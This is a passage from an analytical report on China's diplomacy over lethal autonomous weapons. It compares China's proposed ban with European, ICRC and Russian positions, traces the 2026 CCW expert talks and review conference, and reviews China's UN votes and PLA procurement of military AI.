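Seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed outlawing lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". Their ban is wider than China's because it does not require a weapon to learn or to kill indiscriminately. It would cover the swarm even if the swarm attacked only tanks, provided that no commander remained responsible for it. But it has a similar weakness to China's, because an army could argue that an officer ordered the swarm's launch or the sentry's installation, so neither weapon was outside the chain of command.

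For the remaining weapons, the Europeans proposed "appropriate human control", accountability and measures to reduce risk. China's demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any time is more definite than the European proposal, and its wording on human control is also stricter than the Blueprint's.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, would prohibit much more than China would. Since 2021 it has recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and all autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limiting the kinds of target and where, for how long and on what scale the weapons operate, and requiring human supervisors who can intervene.

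The ICRC's rules would prohibit the sentry because it targets people, and the swarm because it is unpredictable. The recallable munition could remain legal if it attacked only radar vehicles, but not if its operators set it to hunt soldiers. China's 2022 paper mentions the difference between weapons aimed at people and weapons aimed at equipment, but only as a concept for the experts to clarify, and it bases no prohibition on it.

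Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for bans similar to those the ICRC proposes. At the other extreme, Russia told the 2022 talks that autonomous weapons needed no new restrictions. China is closer to the Europeans than to Türk or Russia, because it accepts that a new prohibition is necessary but would apply it to the fewest weapons.

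### Conditions for a treaty

China still supports a binding agreement in principle, but it now attaches conditions. In October 2025 its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it supported negotiating one "when the conditions are mature". According to Mako, this means states must first agree on a working description of the weapons and on the scope of the rules. He quotes a similar condition from a 2024 Chinese statement.

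China makes agreement on scope a condition for negotiating. Because any state in a consensus forum can withhold agreement, this condition lets any government that dislikes a treaty, including China's, delay the start of negotiations. Wanting a definition before a ban is reasonable, since states cannot comply with a rule if they do not understand what it covers, but governments often settle definitions during a negotiation.

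China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, contains neither the five characteristics nor a call for a binding instrument. In it, China supported further work by the experts under their existing mandate and wanted "substantive progress as soon as possible". The omissions do not show that China had abandoned its proposal, because the paper covers the whole convention, much of it concerns mine clearance, and the foreign ministry had repeated its conditional support for a treaty a month earlier. Mako also found that China still required all five characteristics in the 2025 expert talks.

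### The experts' report of September 2026

Since 2024 the Group of Governmental Experts had worked under a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, said the chair's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 states supported that view a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

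On the second-last day of the final session, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained why he had deleted a disputed paragraph, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He did not name the delegations that had objected. Austria regretted the deletion because the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other things. The chair suggested that future negotiations could return to the matter. This left open whether a ban should go beyond use, a question China had answered narrowly in 2018.

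The experts adopted their report by consensus at the end of that week. A few days later, In den Bosch summarised it for a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. The agreed elements include a description of lethal autonomous weapons, the application of international humanitarian law, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk and preserve accountability. His summary does not include China's five tests. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

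China welcomed the report at the preparatory meeting. It supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and hoped the review conference would agree by consensus on a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next stage. In its general statement, China also favoured new rules for emerging technologies, according to the United Nations' transcript of the opening debate (2026).

These statements put China between the two sides of the debate. Austria, New Zealand and Sri Lanka asked for a mandate to negotiate, and Sri Lanka specified a legally binding agreement. Russia saw no convincing reason for additional restrictions. Unlike Russia, China wanted new rules, but in these statements it did not ask for negotiations to begin or specify that the rules should be binding.

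### The review conference of November 2026

The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Edwards reported that campaigners counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. The campaigners named the United States, Israel and Russia among the opponents, but the list is partial, so it is unclear where they placed China. Two days later, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

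The conference overran and ended on 21 November. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report in Arab News, calls the outcome a "softened agreement". After Russia objected to the word "negotiate", the nations compromised by giving the experts two more years to draw up an instrument, without deciding its legal force.

The result fits what China requested in September, since the work continues within the CCW under a mandate all parties could accept. China did not block the result, but that does not show whether it would have accepted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Russia's objection and American opposition to binding rules are not evidence of China's view.

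The experts' report, however, weakens one of China's reasons for waiting. China wanted the parties to agree on a description of the weapons before negotiating, and in September they adopted one by consensus. Because they adopted it "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", China can still reopen the definition. If it doesn't, its remaining condition is agreement on scope, and its own insistence on all five characteristics is one of the obstacles to that agreement.

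## China's UN votes and its own military programmes

China voted for both UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in general. It abstained on all three resolutions on autonomous weapons and on the one on AI in nuclear command systems.

| Subject | Year | For, against, abstaining | China | What the Assembly asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2023 | 152-4-11 | Abstained | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
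| Autonomous weapons | 2024 | 166-3-15 | Abstained | Informal consultations in New York |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025 | 164-6-7 | Abstained | Completion of the CCW experts' work, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| Military AI | 2024 | 159-2-5 | In favour | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
| Military AI | 2025 | 167-5-5 | In favour | Informal exchanges in Geneva |
| AI in nuclear command | 2025 | 118-9-44 | Abstained | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems |

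The United States and Russia voted against all three resolutions of December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China was more favourable than either of them on all three. It was almost certainly one of the 167 states that voted for the military AI resolution, because the summary names the states that opposed it or abstained and China is not among them, and China took part in the other two votes that day.

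### Autonomous weapons

The Assembly's first request, in 2023, only asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions, but China abstained. China did not obviously disagree with the concern behind the request. When the First Committee approved the draft, Egypt's delegate warned that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). China's ambassador had told the Security Council much the same four months earlier.

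The 2025 resolution also reflects concerns that China shares. The dangers it lists include an arms race, miscalculation and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). China had named arms races and miscalculation in its own UN submission that April.

China more likely objected to the steps the Assembly proposed. The Assembly looked ahead to negotiations, whereas China wanted to negotiate only "when the conditions are mature". The Assembly also encouraged governments to hold further exchanges on a "comprehensive and inclusive" basis, which would widen the discussion beyond the CCW. An objection to this wider discussion fits China's record better, because China had already abstained in 2023, when the Assembly asked only for views. China's delegation explained its 2025 vote in the First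 Committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). It wrote that month that the CCW is the "most appropriate forum".

An abstention is a mild form of dissent, and China did not request the vote. The Assembly can adopt a resolution without a vote if no member asks for one, but the United States, Iran and Russia requested votes on this one. China goes further when it objects strongly. In the same session, it joined other states in requesting votes on a Japanese resolution about nuclear disarmament, then voted against the resolution as a whole.

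The UN library's entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China as an additional sponsor, although China abstained in the vote. The entry also lists Russia, which voted against, so the recorded vote is a better guide to China's position.

The First Committee took up autonomous weapons again in October 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 states in favour, seven more than in the committee a year earlier. That total does not show whether China changed its vote.

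### AI in nuclear command

Mexico proposed the resolution on nuclear command systems, in which the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems, including any that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. Six nuclear-armed states voted against it and the other three, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not vote against it.

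China's abstention does not show that it refuses to keep humans in control, because five states that had accepted the Blueprint's clause on human control of nuclear weapons did not support Mexico's text either. South Korea and the Netherlands abstained, according to the First Committee's roll call in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). The United States, Britain and France voted against the text.

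The scope of the demand may have mattered more. In Lima, Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Assembly's wording, like the Blueprint's, covers whole systems of command, control and communications. But China also abstained on both paragraphs that the committee voted on separately, so it did not single out either one as its only difficulty. China's delegation explained this vote to the committee, as it did its vote on autonomous weapons.

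Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, was more hopeful in mid-2026, saying that countries broadly agree on keeping AI out of nuclear command and control (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). They may agree on the principle, but the December 2025 vote shows that the nuclear-armed states would put little of it into a resolution.

### Does China prefer UN forums?

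Chinese diplomats often say that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, including at the first REAIM summit. China's record on military AI in general is consistent with this position. It voted for the resolution that set up the 2026 Geneva exchanges, and its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke at them in June, repeating the call for prudence and human control of weapons. The exchanges covered the Secretary-General's report, existing and new proposals for norms, and possible next steps. Governments could share opinions but were not negotiating rules, so China did not take on any commitments by participating.

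China also restated its policy at the First Committee in October 2026, when Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, set out four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. He supported a UN role in developing governance frameworks and said countries should not use AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). Of the four principles, human control is the only one a weapons designer could apply without further explanation.

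On autonomous weapons, however, China prefers the CCW to the UN General Assembly. A preference for "the UN" does not explain this choice, because the Assembly is the UN's main representative organ and has more members than the CCW. The CCW is not strictly a UN body, although UN staff support its meetings. Its consensus rule gives China a veto that it lacks in the Assembly.

One reasonable argument for the choice is that the CCW brings together the states that build advanced weapons, and a treaty that Russia and the United States refused to join would do little to limit the most capable armed forces. The argument is less convincing because the Assembly's 2025 resolution called on the CCW's own parties to finish their work, rather than trying to take the subject away from the CCW, and China still abstained. China could reply that the resolution also encouraged talks elsewhere, but it is hard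 to see how informal talks in New York would have stopped the experts in Geneva from reaching agreement.

The veto is a simpler explanation for the pattern, though this is an inference about motive. As long as another major power objects, as Russia did at the November 2026 review conference, China can support a binding agreement in principle without having to show whether it would accept a particular one.

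China is also willing to put forward resolutions that divide the Assembly. In 2021 it introduced one on the peaceful uses of technology, which the Assembly adopted over the opposition of the United States and most of its allies. Sun announced in October 2026 that China would submit a new version, and called peaceful use an "inalienable right of all countries".

China might still join a treaty that the Assembly adopted by vote. It abstained in the vote on the Arms Trade Treaty but later joined it. Some Chinese experts would rather start with talks with the United States than with either forum. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued at the same event as Geiss that the two countries should lead in writing the rules and not wait for Europe. That is his own opinion, but the Lima statement came out of roughly this kind of bilateral approach.

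### What the Chinese military is buying

China has called for prudence while expanding its own military AI. In October 2022, a year before he announced the Initiative, Xi told the Communist Party's national congress that China would "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". The best public evidence of what followed is in the tenders and contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, publishes, though it releases only some of them.

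Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) made the first large study of these records in *Harnessed Lightning*, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published in 2020. About a third were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, including drones. Others were for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, electronic warfare and target recognition. They estimated from this sample that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and thought this was roughly comparable with US military spending on AI.

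The dollar figure is much less certain than the list of purposes, because the researchers had to extrapolate from contracts the PLA chose to publish and the total depends on what counts as AI. A drone that plans its own route and one that picks its own target could both appear in the records as "intelligent" equipment.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a later study from the same centre, looked mainly at suppliers. It analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and research institutes with long military ties were still the leading suppliers, but most of the organisations that won more than one contract were companies that reported no state ownership. The two studies collected and selected their records differently, so the eightfold difference in their counts is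 not evidence that purchases grew that much after 2020.

The finding about suppliers makes the dispute over export controls harder to settle. If ordinary technology companies also equip the PLA, it is harder for a foreign government to allow chip sales to civilian firms without helping the military, but controls also hurt many civilian businesses.

*Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), a Reuters review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records, describes particular systems. One was a vehicle from Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, that could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, using a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The PLA also sought robot dogs, in a tender, that would scout in packs and clear explosives. Researchers at Beihang University, which has close military links, were using DeepSeek to improve drone swarms' decisions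 against small, slow, low-flying targets. Reuters could not establish whether all of these products had been built, and a patent does not show that a weapon works.

Chinese drone swarms date back to at least 2017, when the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group flew 119 fixed-wing drones together, a record at the time. The drones launched and kept formation as a group, but the demonstration did not show them finding and attacking targets under fire, which is the capability debated at the CCW.

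Some Chinese specialists doubt that the technology is ready. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts worried about poor data, weak testing and systems that commanders could not trust. These concerns give China practical reasons, apart from diplomacy, to be cautious. They could also make it less cautious if commanders feared that the United States would solve the problems first.

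Purchasing records reveal little about human control, the point on which China has been firmest. An outsider can learn that the PLA ordered a drone with target-recognition software, but not whether an operator must approve each attack, or whether that rule would still apply if the radio link were jammed in a war. The operating rules and the most sensitive contracts are secret. None of these studies documents a Chinese weapon with all five characteristics listed in China's proposed ban, but the researchers were not looking for one.

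The studies are therefore good evidence that China is developing military AI on a large scale, but they provide little evidence about whether it uses the technology responsibly. Large-scale development does not contradict the Initiative, which contains no call for states to stop developing military AI. It is harder to reconcile with China's pledge in the 2025 white paper to stay out of any AI arms race.

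### China's reply

China answers that it is modernising for defence and that the United States is driving the competition. In its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, it accused the United States of having "provoked and intensified competition among major countries" and of undermining strategic stability. It also predicted that "intelligent warfare" was coming and warned that Chinese forces risked falling a technological generation behind. On this view, China would be imprudent not to buy military AI. Its 2025 submission to the UN allows for the same argument, since it accepts that states may strengthen their "legitimate defense capabilities".

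Some of the evidence supports China. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated American military spending in 2024 at $997 billion, about three times its estimate for China. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years.

However, the Pentagon justified Replicator by pointing to China, whose main advantage, it said, was having more ships, missiles and troops. Each government cites the other's forces as the reason for its own, and total budgets cannot show which is reacting to the other. China's reply is a better defence of having military AI than of withholding information about it, because a country that builds only in self-defence could still publish how it reviews new weapons or when a human must approve an attack. Armed forces normally keep some capabilities secret, but China could describe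 those two procedures in general terms without telling an enemy much about how to defeat its weapons.
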